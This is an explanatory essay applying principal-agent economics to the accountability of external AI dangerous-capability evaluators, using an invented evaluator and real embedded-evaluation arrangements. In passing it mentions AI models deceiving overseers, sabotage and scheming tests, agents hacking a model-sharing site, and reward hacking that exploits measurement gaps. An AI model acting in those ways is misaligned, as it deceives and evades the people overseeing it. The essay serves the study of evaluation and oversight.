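# Holding AI evaluators accountable for process when outcomes cannot be observed

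## What does an AI evaluator do, and why can its results rarely be checked?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence model could do something seriously harmful, such as break into a company's computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. Developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, run many of these tests themselves and also bring in outsiders. An evaluator is a person or organization that tests a model and reports on its dangers, and the word below means an outsider unless stated otherwise. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, outsiders may check the developer's own tests, apply their own methods, or contribute expertise the developer lacks. OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of the model's ability to work alone for long stretches,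 deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems.

If the model does the harmful thing during such a test, the testers have a recording of it, and anyone allowed to see the recording can check the verdict. If the model keeps failing to do it, the testers must decide whether the failures are due to the model or the test.

That is hard to decide because a language model does not show its full ability on request. Its performance depends on the wording of the task, the tools it has, the computing power it can use and any further training it gets. Elicitation means using these to draw out the most a model can do. Under-elicitation means falling short of that, so that the test understates the danger. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, the evaluator METR had less time with OpenAI's o3 model before its 2025 release than with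 earlier models, and expected that more elicitation effort would raise the scores.

Good elicitation needs help from the developer. Testers want a "helpful-only" version of the model, which follows even dangerous instructions, as well as permission to train it further and access to the engineers who know its quirks. Elicitation also takes skill, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that few people combine that skill with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. A verdict of "no dangerous capability found" therefore depends on how well the testers searched as well as on what the model can do.

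### One evaluation, from contract to report

Suppose a developer, Tamarind, plans to release a model, Tamarind-5, in six weeks. (This example is invented.) Tamarind hires Pell, a small evaluator, to find out whether the model can break into and take over a mid-sized company's network with no human help. Under the contract, Pell gets a fixed fee of $300,000, four weeks, a helpful-only version of the model and $60,000 of computing. Three testers will do the work. Tamarind may strike confidential details from the report before anyone else reads it.

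Pell's test has forty tasks. Thirty-nine are pieces of an attack, such as finding a flaw in a program or stealing a password, and the fortieth is a complete attack on a simulated network. In the first week the testers connect the model to its tools and fix a fault in their own software that caused many early failures by cutting commands off too soon. In the second week the model gets ten attempts at each task. Each attempt costs about $600 for the network and $100 for any other task, and Pell has $15,000 left for computing afterward. The model solves thirty-one of the thirty-nine pieces at least once and fails all ten attempts at the network.

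The third week matters most. Transcripts show that in two of the ten failed attacks, the model completed most of the attack before reaching its token limit. The testers could raise the limit, rewrite the instructions, set several copies of the model to work together, or train it on records of successful attacks. All of this is slow and may yield nothing, and they could instead spend the week tidying tables.

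In the fourth week, Pell writes a twelve-page report. Everyone will read its main finding, that Pell found no evidence that Tamarind-5 can carry out a full network attack unaided. Tamarind cuts two paragraphs from the report, quotes the finding in the documents it publishes with the model, and releases the model on time. But in the third week, the testers tidied tables instead of doing extra work. Nobody outside Pell can tell whether that work would have turned up a working attack and changed the finding, or turned up nothing and left it the same.

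If attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2% and ten attempts, that is about 82%. Pell would therefore probably miss a capability even though a criminal who made a thousand attempts would succeed about twenty times. Reducing the chance of a miss to below 5% would take about 150 attempts and cost $90,000, which is more than the whole computing budget.

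Elicitation aims to raise *p*, the chance that a single attempt reveals the capability, instead of adding attempts. If better tools and instructions raise *p* from 2% to 20%, ten attempts miss the capability only about 11% of the time. If a faulty set-up holds *p* at zero, no number of attempts will reveal it.

### The evaluators and their terms in 2026

Real contracts are harder to examine than Pell's. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), access to non-public information depends on one-off agreements whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

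Three evaluators come up often. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is an American nonprofit best known for measuring how long and complex a task a model can complete alone. Developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people in charge of it. Its July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, listed in its *Scheming research*, covered strategic deception and sabotage. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests models by agreement with developers, reports to them before release and publishes some of its findings.

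Secrecy is normal in this work. Even internally, METR restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who discuss it under codenames (METR, 2026).

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against this practice. Tests of the final version could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. METR had already tried a broader approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. From August on, developers began letting evaluators work inside their companies.

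Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a METR team had started work with "employee-like access". According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026), six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in categories that it fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

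A METR study published three weeks later shows how much evidence can still be left out of a public report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, a broader question than whether one model can do one dangerous thing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks from August 12 and held about fifteen interviews, and METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, a wider right than the one it had described in October, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic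 had made cuts.

A British parliamentary committee then asked about the missing material. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on December 4 to share it, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has spelled out its conditions most fully. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of unpaid work on site, starting in early December, to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior in its models. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on every request for further access. It may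 ask for redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and the complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under an unusual rule in its publication terms, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from interviews with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. METR plans to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. METR will set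 its own priorities within the agreed access.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce says its own pilot also fell short of that access. Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, also objects to the Anthropic arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last point is hard to answer while companies grant access voluntarily. Still, METR has published findings unwelcome to Anthropic.

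### Why time rarely settles the matter

Readers who cannot inspect the evidence can rarely check a verdict about the most serious dangers by waiting to see whether it was correct.

Catastrophes are rare, even when an evaluator is careless. Suppose a careless evaluator wrongly clears one model in ten, and one wrongly cleared model in a hundred leads to a disaster. On average, that evaluator would issue a thousand verdicts for each disaster, so the public could learn almost nothing about its care from a decade without one. Warnings are also hard to check, because people act on them. If Pell had reported that Tamarind-5 could take over a network, Tamarind might have delayed the release or restricted access. No attack would have followed, and nobody could tell whether Pell had prevented one or raised a false alarm.

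Safeguards also make the results harder to check. Pell tested a version of the model that does not refuse requests, while the public gets a monitored version that does. If no one misuses the model for a year, the capability may be absent or the safeguards may be hiding it. The second explanation is plausible because, as the Frontier Model Forum reports, training a model to behave often changes it only shallowly and leaves harmful capabilities within reach.

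Even when harm occurs, it is difficult to link it to one test. An attacker may have used several models and considerable human skill. Tamarind may have updated the model since Pell tested it, or the attack may have relied on tools that did not exist then. Brundage and colleagues warn that the conclusions of an accurate assessment can become misleading within days or weeks.

Checking is still possible. Another team may later get Tamarind-5 through the simulated network and show what Pell missed. But even people with inside access can disagree about the right verdict. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

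### Judging the work instead of the verdict

Economists would describe Pell's third week in terms of moral hazard. A principal wants a job done, and an agent does it on the principal's behalf. Moral hazard is the agent's temptation to do less than promised when the principal cannot see the agent's effort. It can arise without bad faith, because a tired team with a deadline and a plausible negative result has reason enough to stop looking.

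It is not always obvious who the principal is in an evaluation. Tamarind, the developer, is one candidate because it signs the contract. The regulator is another, since it may rely on the report to decide whether Tamarind has met its duties, and so is the public, which bears the harm if Pell is wrong. These principals can want different things. Tamarind has good reasons to learn of a real danger before its customers do, but it also has a release date, so a shallow search that finds no danger may suit it, even though that search fails the public. Working without a fee removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator to satisfy the developer, because the evaluator still depends on the developer for access next time.

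If nobody can observe whether an evaluator's verdicts are right, a principal can try to judge the work that led to them. This is process accountability, which means rewarding or judging the evaluator by its methods, effort and records. Outcome accountability instead depends on whether the verdict proved right. A principal using outcome accountability would judge Pell by whether it was right about Tamarind-5's ability to take over a network. A principal using process accountability would look at the ten attempts, the unspent $15,000 and what the testers did in the third week.

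A conclusion can be correct even when the evidence given for it is inadequate. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found that the report's evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR based its own agreement on later evidence, including its tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It expected Anthropic to revise the report without changing the verdict on Opus 4.6.

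## When is it better to pay for method and effort than for results?

A principal who cannot see an agent's effort can still pay for things that effort makes more likely, such as a good result or a thorough record. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) worked out when each belongs in a contract. In his model, the agent chooses a level of effort, *a*, that the principal cannot see. Effort and luck together produce a payoff *x*, which both sides can see, and the principal pays the agent *s*(*x*). In one example, the agent repairs machines. Better repairs make a machine run longer on average, but even a well-repaired machine may break down the next day.

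If the principal could see effort, the contract could require it and divide the risk from luck however suits both sides. When effort is hidden, a fixed wage gives the agent no reason to work, so pay has to vary with *x*. The agent then bears more of the risk, and an agent who dislikes risk wants compensation for it. The best contract gives enough incentive while adding as little risk as possible.

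### The pay rule and the informativeness principle

Let *f*(*x*, *a*) be the probability of payoff *x* when the agent's effort is *a*, and let *f*ₐ be the change in that probability when effort rises slightly. The best pay rule satisfies

*G*′(*x* − *s*) / *U*′(*s*) = λ + μ · *f*ₐ(*x*, *a*) / *f*(*x*, *a*)

Here *G*′ is the value of one more dollar to the principal, and *U*′ is its value to the agent. The constant λ sets the general level of pay, which must be high enough for the agent to accept the job. The constant μ measures how much the incentive problem matters, and Holmström proves that μ is positive.

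Without the last term, the formula would describe pure risk-sharing. All the incentive comes from the likelihood ratio *f*ₐ/*f*. The ratio is positive for payoffs that hard work makes more likely, so the agent gets more for these than under pure risk-sharing, and negative for payoffs that hard work makes less likely, so the agent gets less. Pay therefore depends on what can be inferred about effort from the payoff. If the agent's effort has no effect on the likelihood of a huge profit, the ratio is zero and the agent gets no incentive bonus for it.

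Now suppose both sides can also see a signal *y*, such as a supervisor's notes. The formula stays the same, with *f*(*x*, *y*, *a*) in place of *f*(*x*, *a*), so pay should depend on *y* only if the ratio does. Suppose the probability splits into two factors:

*f*(*x*, *y*, *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*, *a*)

Effort appears only in *h*, so the ratio reduces to *h*ₐ/*h*, which is the same for every *y*. Anyone who knows *x* learns nothing more about effort from *y*, so pay should not depend on *y*.

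If the probability does not split this way, *y* carries extra information. The principal can then pay slightly less when *y* suggests shirking and slightly more when it suggests work, leaving the agent no worse off on average. A small enough change strengthens the incentive while adding almost no risk, and the two sides can share the gain. Under this informativeness principle, pay should depend on a signal if and only if the signal adds information about effort. In the repair example, it helps to know whether the part that failed was one the repairman looked after.

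The principle applies even when the signal is very noisy. Holmström concludes that even casual supervision can benefit both sides if collecting the information and writing it into the contract cost nothing. But the principle does not show how much a signal is worth, which matters once collecting it costs money. Economists nevertheless regard the result as unusually general. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2018) describes its influence on research on executive pay, insurance and regulation.

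### What a process record is worth when nobody sees the result

In a dangerous capability evaluation, the payoff *x* would be the harm that a correct verdict prevents, which people usually cannot observe in time to base pay on it. Dropping *x* from the formula leaves the ratio *g*ₐ(*y*, *a*)/*g*(*y*, *a*), where *g* is now the probability of each possible record of the work. If effort does not change these probabilities, the ratio is zero, a flat fee is the best contract, and the agent has no financial reason to work. In Holmström's setting, a record of effort improves on an incentive that the payoff already provides, but without a visible payoff the record has to provide the whole incentive.

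Harris and Raviv (1979) found that a principal gains nothing from monitoring an agent who does not mind risk, because pay tied to the payoff already solves the problem. That argument against monitoring does not apply to an evaluator, even one that does not mind risk, because no contract can tie its pay to a disaster that did not happen.

Suppose that in Pell's third week, a proper search for a working attack costs Pell $30,000 more than tidying tables, and an experienced reader grades the log of the week's work. A careful team gets a good grade with probability 0.9 and a careless team with probability 0.3. If the principal pays a bonus *b* for a good grade, care raises Pell's expected bonus by (0.9 − 0.3)*b*. This increase must be at least $30,000 to cover the extra cost, so the smallest bonus that works is $50,000.

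If Pell works carefully, it then receives $45,000 on average, which is $15,000 more than its care costs. The principal has to leave Pell that profit because Pell would also collect $15,000 on average by working carelessly. A bad grade is stronger evidence than a good one, because a bad grade is seven times as likely after careless work as after careful work, while a good grade is only three times as likely after careful work as after careless work. Holmström's rule would therefore cut pay sharply after a bad grade, but a small evaluator may be unable to afford a large penalty.

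If a careless team can pad the log with plausible entries and so get a good grade with probability 0.8, the difference shrinks to 0.1. The minimum bonus then rises sixfold to $300,000, as much as Pell's entire fee. The padded log is still informative, so by Holmström's principle it still has some value.

That calculation treats padding as free. If padding a log cost $25,000 in staff time, a careless team would save only $5,000 by skipping the search, and a bonus of $50,000 would be enough again. A useful log therefore consists of entries that real work produces anyway and that are expensive to invent, though the principal still needs some way to catch fabricated records.

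The principal does not have to grade every log. Holmström points out that a signal is still informative even if the principal checks it only at random. If the reader grades half of the logs, the bonus has to double to $100,000, but Pell's average payment for careful work stays at $45,000.

The example also assumes that Pell has only one task. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalls that his work moved on to jobs with several tasks, where paying for one can draw effort away from the others.

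### Inputs or outputs

*Input Versus Output Monitoring* (Khalil and Lawarrée, 1995) finds that when a principal can monitor either an agent's inputs or its output, the better choice depends mainly on who keeps what is left after everyone else has been paid. Monitoring inputs is more efficient if the principal keeps it, and monitoring output is more efficient if the agent does. An evaluator keeps none of the benefit of a prevented disaster, so this result favors monitoring inputs.

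Paying for inputs works less well when the principal does not know which inputs are useful. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, illustrates this with a construction company that runs projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so it tells its manager there what to do, checks that the work happens and pays a salary. In Armenia it has little idea what the manager should be doing, so it leaves the decisions to the manager and ties pay to profit.

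In Prendergast's model, the agent knows which of several tasks is most productive but also has a personal favorite. If the agent is free to choose and is paid only for effort, they work hard on the favorite. Paying for output makes them choose the productive task, but output costs more to monitor. Suppose two tasks look equally good to the principal and their returns vary independently with standard deviation σ. Letting the agent pick the better one raises the expected return by about 0.56σ, so output pay is better when σ is large enough for this gain to exceed the extra monitoring cost. The model fits evidence that companies are more likely to franchise outlets that are hard to monitor directly, such as those far from headquarters.

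By this argument, Pell resembles the manager in Armenia. Its testers have read the transcripts and know better than a developer or regulator which elicitation method to try next. If a contract paid them by the hour, they could spend many hours on whichever method they found most comfortable.

Prendergast's conclusion, however, depends on a good measure of output. A surgeon whose pay depends on survival rates can avoid risky patients, and colleagues are more likely to notice this in routine operations than in experimental surgery. If output becomes much easier to distort as a job becomes more uncertain, the conclusion reverses, and paying for inputs is better in the most uncertain jobs. AI evaluation seems to be one of these jobs, because its most important output usually cannot be observed. If so, paying for inputs is better even though the principal does not know exactly which inputs to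 pay for.

Prendergast also describes a compromise for intermediate cases. The principal rules out the least promising tasks, lets the agent choose among the rest, and pays for effort. Pell's contract could exclude formatting work from the third week and leave the choice of elicitation method to the testers.

Evaluators do have one visible output, a recording of the model doing the dangerous thing, and a principal could pay a bounty for it. Suppose one model in twenty has the capability, and a third week of careful work raises the chance of finding it from 20% to 80%. The extra week then raises the chance of earning the bounty by only three percentage points (0.05 × 0.6), so the bounty would have to be $1 million to justify $30,000 of work. Most careful evaluators would never collect it, because most of the models they test would not have the capability.

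### Paying for a report that survives review

Other people often check an evaluator's report before anyone relies on it. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026) examines whether a principal can use the outcome of that check to pay the evaluator for the effort behind the report.

In Ye's model, an analyst investigates a yes-or-no question and files a first report. Reviewers who cannot see the analyst's effort then keep or change the answer until there is a final report. The first report is correct with probability α, which is higher if the analyst was careful. *S*, the chance that the final report is correct when the first was correct, measures how well review preserves good work. *R*, the chance that the final report is correct when the first was wrong, measures how well review repairs mistakes.

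Suppose the principal eventually learns the truth but no longer has the first report. It can pay a bonus if the final report is correct, which happens with probability

α*S* + (1 − α)*R*

If care raises α by Δ, it raises this probability by Δ(*S* − *R*).

Suppose instead that the principal keeps both reports but never learns the truth. It can then pay a bonus if the first and final reports agree. They agree if review preserves a correct first report or fails to repair a wrong one, which happens with probability

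α*S* + (1 − α)(1 − *R*)

Care raises this probability by Δ(*S* + *R* − 1).

As long as both differences are positive, agreement gives at least as strong an incentive as final correctness when *S* + *R* − 1 ≥ *S* − *R*, which simplifies to *R* ≥ 1/2. If reviewers miss most mistakes, wrong reports usually survive, so agreement is weak evidence of care. If they repair most mistakes, a report that survives was probably right to begin with. But the final answer is likely to be correct however little work the analyst did, so it is weak evidence of the analyst's care.

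Suppose the first report is correct with probability 0.8 after careful work and 0.6 after careless work. Suppose also that *S* is 0.9, *R* is 0.7, and care costs $30,000, as before.

| The bonus is paid if | After careful work | After careless work | Difference | Minimum bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the final report is correct | 86% | 82% | 4 points | $750,000 |
| the first and final reports agree | 78% | 66% | 12 points | $250,000 |
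| the first report is correct | 80% | 60% | 20 points | $150,000 |

As the last row shows, it would be best to know both the truth and the first report. When the truth is unknown, rewarding agreement costs a third as much as the bonus for final correctness would. If *R* fell to 0.3, the first two rows would swap their differences and bonuses, and final correctness would be cheaper to reward.

More review strengthens this effect. In Ye's numerical example, each reviewer sees only the previous answer and one piece of private evidence. Careful work makes the first report ten percentage points more accurate. From the third review on, agreement is a better measure of care than correctness is. After ten reviews, care raises the chance of a correct final report by 0.7 percentage points and the chance of agreement by 4.5.

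Several of Ye's assumptions fit AI evaluation badly. Ye assumes that the reviewers all want the right answer and takes their diligence as given, but a developer's own staff may be reluctant to overturn a reassuring report shortly before a release date. Ye also assumes that careless work is equally likely to produce either kind of mistake, but careless searches for dangerous capabilities mostly err by missing them. The principal need not know the truth in each case, but it needs some idea of *R* to know whether agreement is worth paying for. Ye suggests estimating *S* and *R* from past cases where the truth came out. In AI evaluation, those would mostly be cases where someone later demonstrated a capability, because correct reassurance is rarely confirmed.

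The most serious limit is that Ye assumes honest reporting. The first report is whatever the investigation produced, and the analyst cannot look at the evidence and file a different answer, whereas real evaluators can.

### Why paying for effort does not secure a truthful report

Demski and Sappington (1987), in *Delegated Expertise*, studied experts who gather information and then act on it. Even if acting takes the expert no effort, the principal cannot check what the expert learned, and so cannot tell whether the action follows from it. Szalay (2008), in *Contracts with endogenous information*, credits them with asking how a contract should change when it must make an expert both gather information and reveal it truthfully.

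Pell's log bonus does only the first of these. Suppose the testers search properly in the third week and find a working attack. They earn the $50,000 for a good log whether or not they report the attack, so the bonus gives them no reason to either hide or disclose it. If a reassuring report would raise Pell's chance of another $300,000 contract by twenty percentage points, not reporting the attack is worth up to $60,000 to Pell, and the log bonus does not offset that.

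An agreement bonus can make matters worse by paying more for no work than for careful work. Suppose that only one model in ten has the capability and the other numbers in the table stay the same. A careful Pell that reports honestly still agrees with the final report 78% of the time. A Pell that does no work and always reports "no dangerous capability" is right 90% of the time, and it agrees with the final report 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time.

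Even after doing the work, Pell would gain by hiding bad news. When its tests point to danger, the chance that the model is dangerous rises only from 10% to about 31%, because false alarms about harmless models outnumber true alarms. A report of danger would survive review about 48% of the time, compared with about 72% for a reassuring report.

Ye notes that strong prior expectations can turn an agreement bonus into a reward for conformity, and proposes a separate payment for each combination of first and final report. An unpopular report that survives review may be better evidence of effort than a popular one. In the example, paying twice as much for a surviving report of danger as for a surviving reassurance would again make it worthwhile for Pell to do the work and report honestly. But the bonuses would have to be about $909,000 for a report of danger and $455,000 for a reassurance, far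 more than anyone pays Pell for the whole evaluation.

Investment firms face a similar problem with junior analysts who recommend for or against deals. *Three Tiers and Thresholds* (Keppo and Li, 2025) shows that a firm that rewards only successful investments encourages its analysts to recommend too many. The paper's contract also pays analysts for advising against a deal that later does badly. This works because firms can often see what became of a company they turned down. But if a developer heeds an evaluator's warning, no one can see what would have happened otherwise.

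When nobody can verify the truth, the principal can hire two experts and make each one's pay depend on both reports. Köhler (2004), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts for Experts*, finds that the best such contract pays an expert when the other reports something more extreme, not when the two reports match. Köhler also describes an earlier model by Prendergast in which pay depends on the principal's own opinion, because the principal has nothing better to judge the report against. Such pay makes the agent work but also makes the agent report what the principal already believes. If this effect is strong enough, the principal does better to pay a fixed wage and accept less effort in exchange for an honest report.

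The informativeness principle is also a weaker guide to contracts when the agent must be induced to report honestly. Dye and Sridharan (2005), in *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, consider an agent who must be paid both to produce a project and to announce truthfully that it is ready. They show that whether a signal belongs in the contract depends both on whether it is informative and on how severe the conflict is between principal and agent.

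In Pell's case, the cheapest protection may be to pay the same bonus for a good log whatever the verdict, and to require that the log contain every transcript. Someone reading the log could then notice a successful attack that Pell left out of the report, unless Pell also left its transcript out of the log.

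## What happens when only part of an evaluator's work can be measured?

Evaluators do at least two kinds of work. They run scripted tests, such as Pell's forty tasks, which anyone can count. They also look for dangers that nobody has written a test for, by following up odd transcripts, building new tools and trying things that may not work. This search is hard to measure because even a skilled search may find nothing.

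Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyzed how pay for one task affects effort on another. In the multitask problem, pay for the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers based on students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure.

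### The multitask model

Suppose an evaluator spends *t*₁ weeks on scripted tests and *t*₂ weeks on open-ended search. The work costs the evaluator *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) and is worth *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) to the principal. The model doesn't require anyone to observe *B*, so it suits a job whose results can't be observed. The principal sees only a noisy measure of the scripted work, *x* = *t*₁ + ε, and pays α*x* + β, where β is a flat fee and α is a bonus per measured week.

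The testers do scripted work until one more week would cost them as much as the bonus. Search earns no bonus, so they do only as much of it as they would do anyway. If they do some of each, the best bonus is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ · *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ is the value of one more week of scripted testing, and *B*₂ is the value of one more week of search. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the number of weeks of search that the testers drop for each extra week of scripted testing. The numerator is the value of the extra testing minus the value of the lost search. The denominator lowers the bonus to allow for risk, and depends on the evaluator's dislike of risk, *r*, and the noise in the count, σ².

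Suppose the evaluator does not mind risk, and an extra week is worth $5,000 if spent on scripted tests and $20,000 if spent on search. If scripted testing displaces no search, the bonus for scripted testing should be $5,000 a week. If each week of scripted testing displaces a fifth of a week of search, the bonus should fall to $1,000. If it displaces a quarter of a week, the bonus should be zero, and if it displaces more than that, the principal should charge the evaluator for running scripted tests.

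### When all effort comes from one pool

Holmström and Milgrom then consider an agent whose cost depends only on total effort, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂). A tester like this does not care which task they do, and will do a certain amount of work without extra pay because work is pleasant up to a point.

Suppose Pell's testers will together do ten weeks of real work for the flat fee, and that working a total of *T* weeks, where *T* is more than ten, costs them $1,000 × (*T* − 10)². Without a bonus, they don't care how the ten weeks are divided between the two tasks, so they will spend five weeks on each if the principal asks.

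With a bonus of one dollar per scripted week, the evaluator spends all ten weeks on scripted tests, because a week of search forgoes the dollar and saves no effort. Any bonus, however small, eliminates search. Raising the bonus to $4,000 leads the evaluator to work two more weeks, which also go to scripted tests.

Holmström and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in a case like this, even for an agent who does not mind risk. They use the result to explain why contracts for home remodeling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. A homeowner cannot measure attention to detail or helpful advice, and a contractor in a hurry would skimp on both. Commercial builders work to more standard specifications, which buyers can check, and their contracts often reward punctuality.

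The proof assumes that the job is worthless if the agent neglects the unmeasured task, which is too strong for AI evaluation because scripted tests catch some dangers by themselves. Suppose each task is worth $100,000 times the square root of the weeks spent on it. Under a flat fee, five weeks on each task are together worth about $447,000. Under the best possible bonus, Pell would hire help and do about sixteen weeks of scripted tests, worth about $364,000 after the extra cost. The flat fee is still better, and would be unless search were worth less than about 57% as much as scripted testing.

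The testers' willingness to work without a bonus matters more. If they would do nothing for a flat fee, the principal would have to pay for scripted tests and give up on search.

Splitting the job avoids this choice. Holmström and Milgrom show that a principal with two agents should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other. One team could then earn a bonus for scripted tests while another received a fixed fee to search for problems, and neither could shift effort from searching to the tests that earn the bonus. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI systems that learn to exploit gaps in what their developers measure.

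### When paying for the measured part helps

Scripted testing sometimes makes search easier. *C*₁₂ is then negative, and the best bonus is higher than the value of the tests alone. In the earlier example, if each week of scripted testing led the evaluator to do an extra fifth of a week of search, the best bonus would rise from $5,000 to $9,000.

This is plausible in AI testing because every scripted run leaves a transcript to search. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed hundreds of these records, along with published work by METR, Apollo Research and others. In some benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), faulty tool use accounted for half or more of the failures. On an airline customer-service benchmark, errors and ambiguities in the tasks hid nearly half of what the best models could reliably do. None of this was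 visible from the scores alone, and reading the logs costs far less than running more tests.

Holmström and Milgrom's formula, however, requires that doing one task reduce the effort the evaluator needs for the other. It is not enough for tests and transcripts to be more valuable together. If the same three people run the tests and read the results, they still have less time for one when they spend more on the other. The condition is more likely to hold when the tests run automatically and use computing instead of staff time. Splitting the work between testers and searchers would then succeed only if the searchers received the transcripts.

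Paying for process can also help when the measure tracks the goal closely. The economist George Baker, whose work Holmström and Milgrom cite, studied measures that reward the wrong mix of actions. In a simple version, the agent chooses efforts *a*₁ and *a*₂, and each has its own cost, ½*a*₁² and ½*a*₂². The efforts are worth *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂ to the principal, who can see only the measure *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂ and pays in proportion to it. The agent divides effort in the ratio *g*₁ : *g*₂, whereas the principal wants *f*₁ : *f*₂. With the best rate of pay, the two sides obtain a share cos²θ of the gain that a perfect measure would give, where θ is the angle between the two directions:

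cos θ = (*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) / (√(*f*₁² + *f*₂²) · √(*g*₁² + *g*₂²))

If scripted tests have a value of 3 per unit of effort and search has a value of 4, a measure that counts only scripted tests achieves 36% of the possible gain. One that gives both tasks equal credit achieves 98%, even though its weights are slightly wrong. If the evaluator can raise the count of scripted tests as easily by padding as by real testing, the measure that counts only those tests achieves 18% instead of 36%.

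In Baker's setting, a distorted measure is weak but not harmful, because effort on one task does not make the other harder. It becomes harmful when the tasks compete for the same hours. Baker also judges a measure by how it responds to the agent's actions, which a correlation can hide. For example, teams that run many tests might also find many dangers simply because they are well funded. In that case, paying a poorer team per test would mostly produce more tests, with few additional dangers found.

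### How watching the method can produce conformity

Even an evaluator that works without a fee, as METR did at Anthropic, wants to look competent so that developers and governments keep inviting it back. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) finds that when experts care only about how able they seem, watching what they do can make their decisions worse.

In this adaptation of Prat's example, Pell must spend its third week on either a standard method or an unusual one, and each is the right choice half the time. Half of all testers are able. An able tester always recognizes when the standard method is right but can only guess when the unusual one is. A weak tester always guesses.

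If the principal sees only whether the choice was right, testers do best by following their own judgment, and they choose correctly 5/8 of the time. If the principal also sees which method they chose, testers who pick the unusual method when the standard one was right prove that they are weak, since an able tester would never do that. Picking the standard method never proves a tester weak, so all testers pick it whatever they think, and they are right only half the time. The principal also can no longer learn who is able.

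Observation does this damage only if one choice is much better evidence of ability than the other. If able testers could recognize at least three-quarters of the cases that call for the unusual method, they would follow their own judgment even while the principal watched. An experiment on financial auditors suggests that evaluators do lean toward familiar methods. In *Does an Audit Judgment Rule Increase or Decrease Auditors' Use of Innovative Audit Procedures?* (Kang, Piercey and Trotman, 2019), auditors favored traditional procedures although they believed innovative ones were more effective.

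Prat also shows that conformity becomes more likely as the consequences become harder to see, because only the fear of being visibly wrong deters it. This is a problem for AI evaluation, where the consequences are usually invisible. But seeing them would not always help. In *Costly transparency*, Fox and Van Weelden find that when one kind of mistake does more harm than another, showing the principal the consequences can push an expert toward the most likely answer and leave the principal worse off. For an evaluator, the most likely answer will often be "no dangerous capability", and a missed danger usually does more harm than a false alarm.

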